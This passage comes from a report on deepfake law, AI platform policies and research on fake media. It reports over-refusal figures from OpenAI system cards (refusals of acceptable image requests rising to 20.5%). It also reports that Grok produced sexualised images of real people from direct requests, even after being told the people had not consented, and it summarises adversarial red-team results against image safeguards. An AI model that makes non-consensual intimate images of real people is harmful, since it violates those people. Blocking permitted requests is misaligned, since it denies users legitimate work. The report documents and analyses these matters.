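Franson still lost, because she waited more than sixteen months to ask the court to block the law. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

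The challengers' lawyers call the test of whether something is "realistic" to a "reasonable person" vague and subjective, according to MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban*. The Liberty Justice Center, which asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, argues that the statute has no exception for parody and that satirists can't rely on the judges' reading. This argument has some merit, because a satirist who wants to be safe in Minnesota has to add a label, which is roughly what Mendez said California could not require. But a short label of the satirist's own design is much less of a burden than California's, and Kohls was already using one.

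Musk's company X is separately challenging the Minnesota law. In July 2025 the court put X's constitutional claims on hold but let it pursue its Section 230 argument (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December the judge denied X's request for an early ruling in its favour because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). According to FindLaw, users might face charges under the law, but the platform probably would not. X then amended its claim, and the state has asked the judge to dismiss the amended claim (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

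### Parody that nobody believes

The leading US case on parody is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had printed a spoof liquor advert with a fake interview in which Jerry Falwell, a famous television preacher, confessed to drunken incest. Small print at the bottom identified it as a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the interview as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

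The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for the distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A parody that nobody believes mainly hurts its target's feelings, and the Court didn't want juries to punish satirists for that, since political cartoons are often meant to hurt.

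This reasoning gets weaker as satire gets more realistic. Readers knew that the Falwell interview was a joke because what he supposedly said was absurd, and seeing it in print didn't make it more believable. A cloned voice suggests that the person really spoke, so listeners can recognise the joke only from the absurdity of the words. The phrase "the ultimate diversity hire" is a fairly strong hint that Harris didn't approve the script. A deadpan fake of a mayor announcing a tax rise would give voters no hint, and its maker could hardly rely on *Falwell* by calling it satire afterwards.

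Some viewers will misunderstand almost any joke, so courts ask what a reasonable person would think. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a Texas newspaper published a satirical story about officials jailing a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it, but the state's supreme court ruled for the newspaper. The court also held that the officials had to show that the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers could reasonably take the story as fact. This standard gives more protection to a satirist whose readers unexpectedly mistake a joke for fact than to someone who deliberately makes a fake as convincing as possible and releases it the night before a vote.

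Satire that fools a reasonable viewer may still be lawful. The mayor would have to show that the fake damaged her reputation, and announcing a tax rise isn't disgraceful. Mendez also relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies. Realistic satire therefore has less protection than the Falwell advert, but a legislature can't ban it just because it might mislead someone.

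### Wrongs that a label can't cure

Suppose a campaign posts a photorealistic picture of a real mayor taking a bribe, with "AI-GENERATED" written clearly across it. Anyone who reads the label knows that the bribe never happened. The mayor's reputation should be fairly safe, because a false accusation, like a fake endorsement, does harm mainly through people who believe it. How well labels work in practice is an empirical question.

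A campaign that labels a deepfake may still have used someone's face without permission. The European Commission says that a label does not excuse breaches of data protection, intellectual property, or image and voice rights, and does not make a non-consensual intimate image lawful. Consent also does not remove the need for a label. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff, and it makes no exception for an executive who approved the video.

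Labels protect the audience from deception, while consent protects the person depicted. Minnesota's election law applies only when both are missing, so a candidate could release an unlabelled fake video of himself rescuing a child from a flood, even if many voters would believe it, because he consented to it. The EU would require a label on that video, and California's AB 2839 would have required a disclaimer.

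A clear label removes most of an American politician's grounds for suing, because *Falwell* gives public figures little remedy for mockery that nobody believes. Sexual deepfakes are the main exception. The DEFIANCE bill would let victims sue despite a label, and the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images applies whether or not the images mislead anyone.

Laws of this kind may also be easier to defend in court. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" in May 2026. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the state had a stronger case than California, because California's law had restricted political speech. xAI, which develops Grok, sued and has twice failed to block the ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). But the judge's reasons included xAI's delay in suing,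 much as in Franson's case, so these failures are weak evidence that the ban is constitutional.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, to protect the victims' privacy. But that case concerned genuine images, which expose something private. A deepfake exposes nothing real, and the Falwell parody was protected even though it was sexual. The state can answer that an intimate deepfake usually isn't a comment on anything and uses someone's likeness for sexual purposes without consent. That is a good answer when the deepfake shows a private citizen, but it would be harder to give for a clearly labelled deepfake of a senator that its maker could plausibly call political satire.

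## Which limits do AI developers and platforms apply?

Most AI developers ban sexual images and gore no matter who appears in them, and add narrower rules about real people. Platforms such as YouTube rely more on realism, because they mainly have to decide what needs a label. The rules about real people have changed most. OpenAI has tried three different ones since 2023.

### Public figures at OpenAI

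In October 2023, OpenAI tried to stop its image generator DALL·E 3 from depicting any public figure. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT refused some requests and removed names from others, a blocklist caught particular names, and a classifier checked the finished images. For example, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became a request for "a political leader" doing the same.

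The rule applied to any identifiable public figure, regardless of the style of the image. The system also removed LeBron James's name from a request for a digital painting of him as a jockey, although nobody would have mistaken the painting for news.

The block worked well in OpenAI's tests. The company had a language model write 500 requests for public figures, and none of the resulting images showed one. It also tried 500 requests from early users that seemed likely to produce a public figure, and about 0.7% did. But the system refused roughly 63% of those requests outright, some of which were presumably harmless jokes.

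OpenAI dropped the block in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o. Under the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could depict adult public figures unless the person had opted out. The company said this would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. An opt-out requires the person depicted to know about the tool and contact the company. This is easy for a film star with an agent, but a town councillor may not know whether she counts as a public figure.

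At launch, the GPT-4o rules barred users from editing uploaded images of photorealistic children, and a classifier sorted uploads to enforce this. Users could still generate a photorealistic child from scratch, subject to OpenAI's other rules. This difference makes sense if the concern is identity rather than realism itself, because a photo-like upload of a child probably shows a real child, whereas a child generated from a text description is usually invented.

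OpenAI also restricted violence based partly on how realistic it looked. It generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts".

OpenAI admitted that such boundaries are hard to draw, and its test results support this. In 1,266 test cases about violent, abusive or hateful images, its filters alone let through a violating image 8.6% of the time. Adding the chatbot's refusals reduced this to 4.8%, but refusals of acceptable requests rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI also acknowledged that people could harass someone with a picture whose meaning only the victim would understand, which no test of realism or subject would catch.

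### Consent through Sora's cameo feature

OpenAI became much stricter in September 2025, when it released Sora 2, which generates video with sound. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI blocked videos of real people unless those people had consented through a feature called cameo. Users created a cameo by making a short recording of themselves and choosing who could use their likeness, and they could withdraw permission later.

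The company moved from an opt-out to an opt-in within six months. It also restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people, since either could depict someone who had not consented.

Other limits still applied when people consented to the use of their likeness. OpenAI ran videos with real people through extra classifiers for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud, and it tested its filter for sexual content separately on videos that used a likeness.

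A cameo shows that a person agreed to be depicted, while face recognition can only identify them. But cameos don't work for people who have died. OpenAI initially let users make videos of historical figures, and in October 2025 it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones.

OpenAI's general usage policies of October 2025 took a middle position by prohibiting the use of someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ban applies only to likenesses of real people that are used without consent and could deceive, so an obvious cartoon of a politician should be acceptable.

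### The risk OpenAI names and the risks it reports

OpenAI's more recent documents describe realism itself as a danger. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI warns that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. It repeats the warning almost word for word in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026).

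OpenAI tested the safeguards for Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 658 of them. In the "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules, but the safeguards caught a smaller share of them, 406. In both modes, about 1% of the generated images broke the rules and got past the safeguards. OpenAI did not break these results down by subject or say how many of the failures showed real people.

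The Images 2.5 evaluation breaks down its results mostly by subject matter. The table shows how often an adversarial prompt led to an unsafe image that the safeguards would not have blocked. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of the new model.

| Category | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexual** | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| **Hate** | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| **Violence and gore** | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
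| **Extremism** | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| **Self-harm** | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| **Political** | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| **Abuse** | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| **Wrongdoing** | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| **Other** | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| **Overall** | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

According to a footnote, "Other" includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards and requests based on images. So readers can't tell from the table how often the system would show a convincing fake of a real person, although that is the new risk the document begins with. Some of these fakes may also be in the sexual and political categories, which makes the total even harder to work out.

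"Other" is also a sizable category. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each row, but the percentages are consistent with about 900 for "Other" and about 190 for "Sexual". The extremism figures are consistent with only 39 prompts. If so, the improvement from 2.56% to zero was a single image. OpenAI notes that none of the differences shown in the rate of unsafe images was statistically significant.

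OpenAI may consider identity when it moderates images, even though the evaluation is organised by subject. Its safeguards examine uploads and prompts together, partly to catch malicious edits. But outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the safeguards have improved enough to handle more realistic images.

### Grok's line between real and imaginary adults

Most big developers refuse to make nudes at all, so they rarely have to ask whether one shows a real person. But in August 2025 Grok's developer xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), Musk said Grok was "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film. The company says it forbids explicit images of real people without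 their consent.

That line depends on identifiability, so the system has to determine whether a person is real. The product made mistakes more likely and more harmful. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that in July 2025 xAI adopted a model that better preserved people's faces when editing photos. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users. People could also ask the Grok account for an edit in a public thread, and the result was public by default.

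Users were already asking Grok to undress people in photos when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

The best early evidence of what these images showed comes from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit. It collected about 20,000 images that the Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any particular content. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the main results:

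- 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women;
- 2% showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire;
- 6% showed public figures, more than 350 people in all, and about a third of them were politicians.

The 53% figure would include an invented woman on a beach or someone who asked for a picture of herself, so it is not a count of non-consensual deepfakes. But 95% of the messages to Grok in the data were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that many users were altering pictures of other people. xAI and X blamed "adversarial users" who got around their safeguards, whereas AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked.

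The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader category and reached a higher figure. It classed 65% of its own sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its estimate that about 23,000 of these images showed children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error could make that estimate wrong by about a fifth in either direction, and any mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty.

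### The January restrictions

X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 or 9 January. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, also quotes a promise to stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but the promise covers only places where such images are illegal.

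The new rule didn't mention realism, so as written it covered a cartoon of a real woman as well as a fake photograph. Its main weakness was that the announcement covered the Grok account and the version of Grok inside X, but not the separate Grok app and website.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took the later measurement on or before the day the restriction was announced, so the limit to paying users and any changes that X had already made are at least as likely to explain the fall as the announced restriction, which people often credit. The figure also excludes the separate app and website, where AI Forensics still found far more explicit material.

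Reports of the same problem continued for months:

- On 15 January, the app and website were still generating photorealistic nudes of real people, according to a timeline by Futurism.
- In February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when testers warned it that the people had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026).
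- In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women among hundreds of public Grok links. Some looked animated and others were highly photorealistic.

The restrictions probably helped. Researchers told WIRED that new filters seemed to have reduced "undressing" content involving real people, and IBTimes UK reported that users complained about the tighter moderation. But when WIRED tried the troubling prompts on rival systems, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them all, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another.

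### What the investigations have found

On 11 June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people depicted, but argued that their users were responsible. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool and offered it commercially.

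His report also held that a deepfake of an identifiable person is that person's personal information even if what it shows is false. He accepted that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards, but he left the matter unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards worked. He recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) explains that he can't force the companies to comply.

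The British regulator Ofcom still has an open case on X. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation. So the British investigation has much the same gap as X's January announcement.

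The European Commission had not decided its case against X by 3 December either. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that X should have assessed Grok in the annual risk reports required by EU platform law, but none of its three reports included such an assessment. She doubts that Europe needed the new ban on nudification systems as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules. Her criticism is fair for X, but platform law doesn't clearly cover the standalone Grok app, whereas the new ban applies to AI systems wherever people use them.

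The British MP Jess Asato sued xAI in July for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under consumer protection laws (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia says the companies misled the public about their safeguards and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. SpaceX Super Intelligence says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

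Virginia also argues that most major developers blocked sexualised images in general to avoid making non-consensual ones. This is a practical argument for a subject matter rule, since confusing a real woman with an imaginary one does much less damage if the system won't make sexualised images of either. The drawback is that adults can't make lawful erotic images of people who don't exist.

### Google, Midjourney, Adobe and Civitai

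The December 2024 version of Google's general policy for generative AI follows the approach that Virginia describes. It bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, whoever appears in it, and separately bans non-consensual intimate imagery. It also bans impersonating a living or dead person to deceive, unless the user discloses the impersonation, so a labelled imitation of a politician may be acceptable. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

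Midjourney's community guidelines have long banned adult content and gore in any style, as well as offensive or inflammatory images of public figures. The rule on public figures depends on both who is shown and how they are portrayed. It is broader than a rule based on realism because an insulting caricature could break it. Political cartoonists would find it hard to work under such a rule.

Adobe bans pornographic material, explicit nudity and graphic violence in its generative AI tools, along with deceptive content that could cause real-world harm. It requires contributors who submit AI images to its stock library either to provide a signed release from any recognisable real person or to declare that the people shown are fictional. A contributor can honestly make that declaration even if a generated face happens to look just like a real person.

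Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, has the strictest identity rule of the four. In May 2025 it banned all content depicting real people, including harmless portraits and models trained to reproduce a particular person. It cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the EU's AI Act, although neither law bans ordinary portraits. Civitai still allows much adult content about fictional characters. Like Grok, it treats real and imaginary adults differently, but because of its blanket ban it has less need to judge what a picture of a real person shows.

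### Labels and removals on Meta, YouTube and TikTok

Meta used to remove a manipulated video only if it was made with AI and showed a person saying words they never said. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined this rule in February 2024. The case involved a crudely edited video that made President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board agreed that the video didn't break the rule, because it wasn't made with AI and didn't show Biden saying words he never said, but called the policy incoherent.

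The Board recommended covering audio as well as video, and actions as well as speech, whatever the editing technique. It also preferred labels to removal when a fake breaks no other rule. Meta largely followed this advice. Since 2024 it has required users to disclose photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered, whether or not a real person appears in it.

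Labels don't replace Meta's rules on sexual deepfakes. In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board considered AI images of two female public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had removed the American woman's image but left the Indian woman's online until the Board took up the case. This was partly because Meta had relied on news coverage to identify such images, and the press had covered only the American case. The Board said both images had to be removed and that the rule should focus on the lack of consent. It also pointed out that most victims are not famous and will never get news coverage.

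A June 2025 decision concerned a fake video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. Meta already banned fake celebrity endorsements, but its ordinary reviewers had to pass cases to specialists to enforce the ban. The problem seems to have persisted. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, criticises the company for not properly assessing scam adverts that use AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can still respond before any final decision.

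YouTube separates realism from identifiability more clearly. Since March 2024, it has required creators to disclose realistic altered or generated content that shows a real person doing something they didn't do, changes footage of a real event or place, or invents a realistic scene. Animation and obvious fantasy don't need a label, but a realistic video of a tornado heading for a real town does, even if it shows no people.

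People can also ask YouTube to remove AI content that looks or sounds like them, under a process it introduced in June 2024. YouTube considers whether the person is uniquely identifiable, how realistic the content is, whether it is labeled, and whether it is parody or otherwise in the public interest. In October 2025 it began offering creators a tool that searches for their faces in other people's videos. Like Sora's cameo, the tool requires people to provide an image of their face.

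TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated scenes and people, but it forbids some content even with a label. It bans AI content with the likeness of a private adult who has not agreed to it, or of anyone under 18. It also bans showing public figures in certain false situations, such as endorsing a product or a candidate. TikTok may therefore allow a labelled video of a mayor dancing but remove the same video of her neighbour.

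The table sorts the main rules by what they test. Where a rule also depends on consent, the identity column says so.

| Rule | Must it look or sound real? | Must it show a real person? | Does the subject matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DALL·E 3, public figures (2023)** | No | Yes | No |
| **GPT-4o, edits of uploaded images (2025)** | Yes | No, but the upload usually does | Yes, a child |
| **GPT-4o, graphic violence (2025)** | Yes | No | Yes |
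| **Sora 2, real people (2025)** | No | Yes, without consent | No |
| **OpenAI usage policies, likeness (2025)** | Yes, in effect | Yes, without consent | No |
| **Grok on X, revealing images (2026)** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Google, pornography** | No | No | Yes |
| **Google, impersonation** | No, but it must aim to deceive | Yes | No |
| **Midjourney, public figures** | No | Yes | Yes, offensive content |
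| **Adobe, nudity and gore** | No | No | Yes |
| **Civitai, real people** | No | Yes | No |
| **Meta, disclosure** | Yes | No | No |
| **Meta, sexual deepfakes** | No express test | Yes, without consent | Yes |
| **YouTube, disclosure** | Yes | No | No |
| **YouTube, removal requests** | One factor among several | Yes | One factor among several |
| **TikTok, labels** | Yes | No | No |
| **TikTok, private adults** | No express test | Yes, without consent | No |

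## Does the harm of a generated image depend on its realism or on whom it shows?

The answer depends on the type of harm. A fake has to look or sound fairly real before anyone mistakes it for a recording, but a plain text lie about the same event can deceive just as many people. The violation that victims of sexual deepfakes describe depends on whose likeness is used, and labeling the image fake doesn't seem to make it acceptable. Apparently nobody has tested whether a cartoon would hurt those victims as much as a photo-like image.

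### Can people still spot fakes?

People mostly can't tell AI-generated images from real photographs if someone has chosen good ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort real photographs from Midjourney images, 20 at a time. They were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, and practice helped little. *Is this real?* (2026) compared people against detection software and also found people close to chance on still images of faces, while the best software was excellent.

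The low accuracy figures describe selected fakes, not everything a generator produces. Pavão deliberately used difficult images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, which tested more than 37,000 people in 2024, used 450 images picked from over 3,000 generated for the study, and still left 68 fakes out of its analysis because almost nobody was in doubt about them. Using selected fakes is a fair test of deception, since a person who wants to deceive will also throw away the bad ones.

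Older research on video found the same dependence on quality. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites a study in which detection accuracy ranged from 24% for high-quality deepfakes to 71% for poorer ones. Because the range is so wide, average accuracy is a poor guide to how detectable any particular deepfake is.

The evidence on voices is older. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of synthetic speech, listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of deepfakes first barely helped them. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with 2,215 people, who found the same deepfake harder to recognise with a computer-generated voice than with a voice actor. Cloned voices have improved since then, so today's listeners would probably do worse.

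All these experiments also asked people to look for fakes, which few people do while scrolling. In 2023, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* tested whether people notice a deepfake without being told to look for one. Those who saw one deepfake among five videos were no more likely to notice anything odd than those who saw only genuine videos. When the researchers warned participants that at least one video was fake, only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

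*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes earlier findings that people judge some AI-generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they do actual human faces. Extra realism may not make such portraits much more deceptive.

### Does a more realistic fake persuade more people?

In autumn 2020, three political scientists showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed. Some of the feeds contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. A deepfake video of the scandal deceived 42% of the people who saw it, an audio version 44% and a text version 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people dislike Warren slightly more than the audio or text did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

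This is good evidence against the idea that deepfakes have a special power over voters. It is weaker evidence that realism doesn't matter, because a headline differs from a video in more than realism. Someone reading a headline has no picture in which to notice flaws.

A better comparison is between a convincing video and an unconvincing one. The same experiment included a skit in which an impersonator acted out the scandal without digital disguise. In early results reported by Nieman Lab, the skit deceived 30% of viewers and the deepfake 47%, though the deepfake figure fell to 42% in the later version of the results. So realism does seem to make a lie on video more deceptive, and an obviously staged video may deceive fewer people than the same lie told without video.

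Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools, and tested them on 443 people. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% for the homemade audio and video fakes and 25% for a better-looking fake from a paid service. This is roughly what we should expect if realism matters. The effect on voting was much less regular. Some of the fakes reduced people's stated willingness to vote for the target by up to 20%, but those of one politician had no effect, and overall the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

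By contrast, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in a study of 2,085 people that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the target's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. The results may conflict because most Americans already had an opinion of Warren in 2020, and a single clip is unlikely to change a settled opinion in any format. Another possible reason is that text works well only when readers already find the story plausible.

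Plausibility may well matter more than picture quality. In a second part of the 2020 experiment, only 21% of participants correctly identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. The clips also differed in quality, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 68-point gap. A fake of a mayor taking a modest bribe is probably more dangerous than an equally polished fake of the same mayor robbing a bank.

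Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, came closest to isolating realism. They kept the message fixed, an educational talk about viruses by an unknown presenter, and changed only how it looked and sounded:

- With 333 people, a ghostly double image laid over the picture lowered the message's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale.
- With 365 other people, a synthetic face and voice together lowered it from 6.2 to 5.6. Neither of them had a significant effect alone.

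These effects are real but small, and viewers of the synthetic versions learned as much about viruses as everyone else. But viewers had little reason to distrust a talk about measles. The same flaws might matter more in a video of a politician confessing to a crime, where viewers have a motive to look for them.

Most of this research probably understates what a good fake can do. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the experiments, found that very few researchers had made their own high-quality deepfakes. Some used well-known YouTube clips, and others asked participants to imagine a deepfake. Participants also typically see a clip or two and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas a voter in a real campaign may see the same lie many times, from friends as well as strangers, and may also hear the target deny it.

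Most political deepfakes are not made to pass as evidence. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a fraction of those in circulation are deceptive.

### What a warning leaves behind

Labelling laws are based on the assumption that people who know a video is fake will disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using a scenario very like the bribery example. Participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. One version was a face-swap deepfake and another was the unaltered film of an actor. Before the video, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video had been flagged as one.

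The table shows the share of people in the second experiment who thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General reminder | "This video is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfake** | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| **Unaltered film** | 90% | 82% | 66% |

In a control group that saw a version with slot machine noise over the confession, the figure was 10%, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In a third experiment, about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, the figure similarly fell from 88% to 56%.

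People who didn't believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining influence. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of participants who were warned and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

That may be less irrational than it sounds. Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew him only from a short introduction and the video. They may have answered as filmgoers do, who know that a murder on screen is fiction and still say that the character did it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small. Only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning in the second experiment, so the 47% figure could easily be off by 17 points in either direction.

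When participants explained why they thought the video was fake, most cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer than half mentioned the warning label. If people accept a label mainly when they can see the flaws themselves, labels may work less well as the flaws disappear.

Studies suggest that the problem extends to real politicians as well as invented officials. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults over a week in 2021. The deepfakes harmed the politicians' reputations even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. This is compatible with Dan's finding that fact-checks reduce the harm.

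Labeling content as AI-generated can only remove the influence it has because people mistake it for something genuine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on written arguments about public policy and found no significant change in how persuasive they were. This is unsurprising, because the quality of an argument for a tax cut doesn't depend on who wrote it. Other cues matter too. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants considered a deepfake more reliable when they had read that the alleged witness was highly credible, although this didn't affect whether they thought it was fake.

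A labelled picture of a mayor taking a bribe is probably much less damaging than an unlabelled one, but it still does the mayor some harm.

### What the people depicted lose

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfakes made without the subject's consent. People considered non-sexual deepfakes substantially less wrong when they were labelled as fictional, but labelling made no such difference for sexual ones. They also judged making and spreading sexual deepfakes to be as harmful as spreading genuine intimate images, and slightly more blameworthy.

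Kugler and Pace's result on labeled sexual deepfakes supports laws that ignore labels, as the DEFIANCE bill would. It doesn't show that realism is irrelevant, though many people take it that way, because a label changes what viewers believe and leaves the picture just as photorealistic. We can't tell from this result whether people would object as strongly to an oil painting or a crude cartoon of the same person.

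Later surveys leave the same gap. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that a partner or a stranger had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Depending on the scenario, the video showed them performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and its maker wanted to harm them, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. Respondents strongly opposed making such videos, especially sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more. Some were more tolerant of people who looked for such videos. But the survey began with an explanation that AI can produce realistic-looking fake media, so respondents presumably pictured a convincing video every time.

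Brigham and colleagues also summarise a ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues. Respondents generally knew little about sexual deepfakes but thought victims had a right to be upset.

Researchers have varied the person depicted much more often than the realism:

- Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US, and found that judgements depended on who the target was, the target's relationship to the maker, and what the maker did with the image.
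- Eaton et al. (2025) surveyed 1,925 adults in the same three countries, who thought that female victims suffered more than male ones. They also thought that Black women suffered less than white or Asian women.
- Fido and colleagues, whom Brigham and colleagues also cite, found that people considered deepfakes of celebrities less harmful than those of other people.

Asking the public about harm has the known weakness that it measures whose suffering other people recognise, so these findings don't show that Black women, men or celebrities actually suffer less.

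The same problem affects the best evidence on identifiability. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims* compared reactions to the person whose face appears in a face swap and the person whose body does. The 321 participants considered the conduct equally criminal in both cases, but expected less harm to the person whose body was used and blamed that person more, particularly if the description mentioned sex work. This may reflect a real difference, because friends and employers recognise faces more easily than bodies. It may also just be prejudice against sex workers.

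For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 perpetrators in June 2024. Victims described anxiety, depression, shame and a sense of violation, much as victims of leaked genuine images do. They also lost control of their own image. One woman, whom the researchers call Kim, said "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out".

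Other harms depended on the fakes being believable. Somebody put sexual deepfakes of a woman called Taylor on a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it, thinking it was her side business. Several victims dreaded having to prove that an image wasn't them. A perpetrator told another woman, Stella, that nobody else would be able to tell the image of her was fake, which he could not have said about a cartoon.

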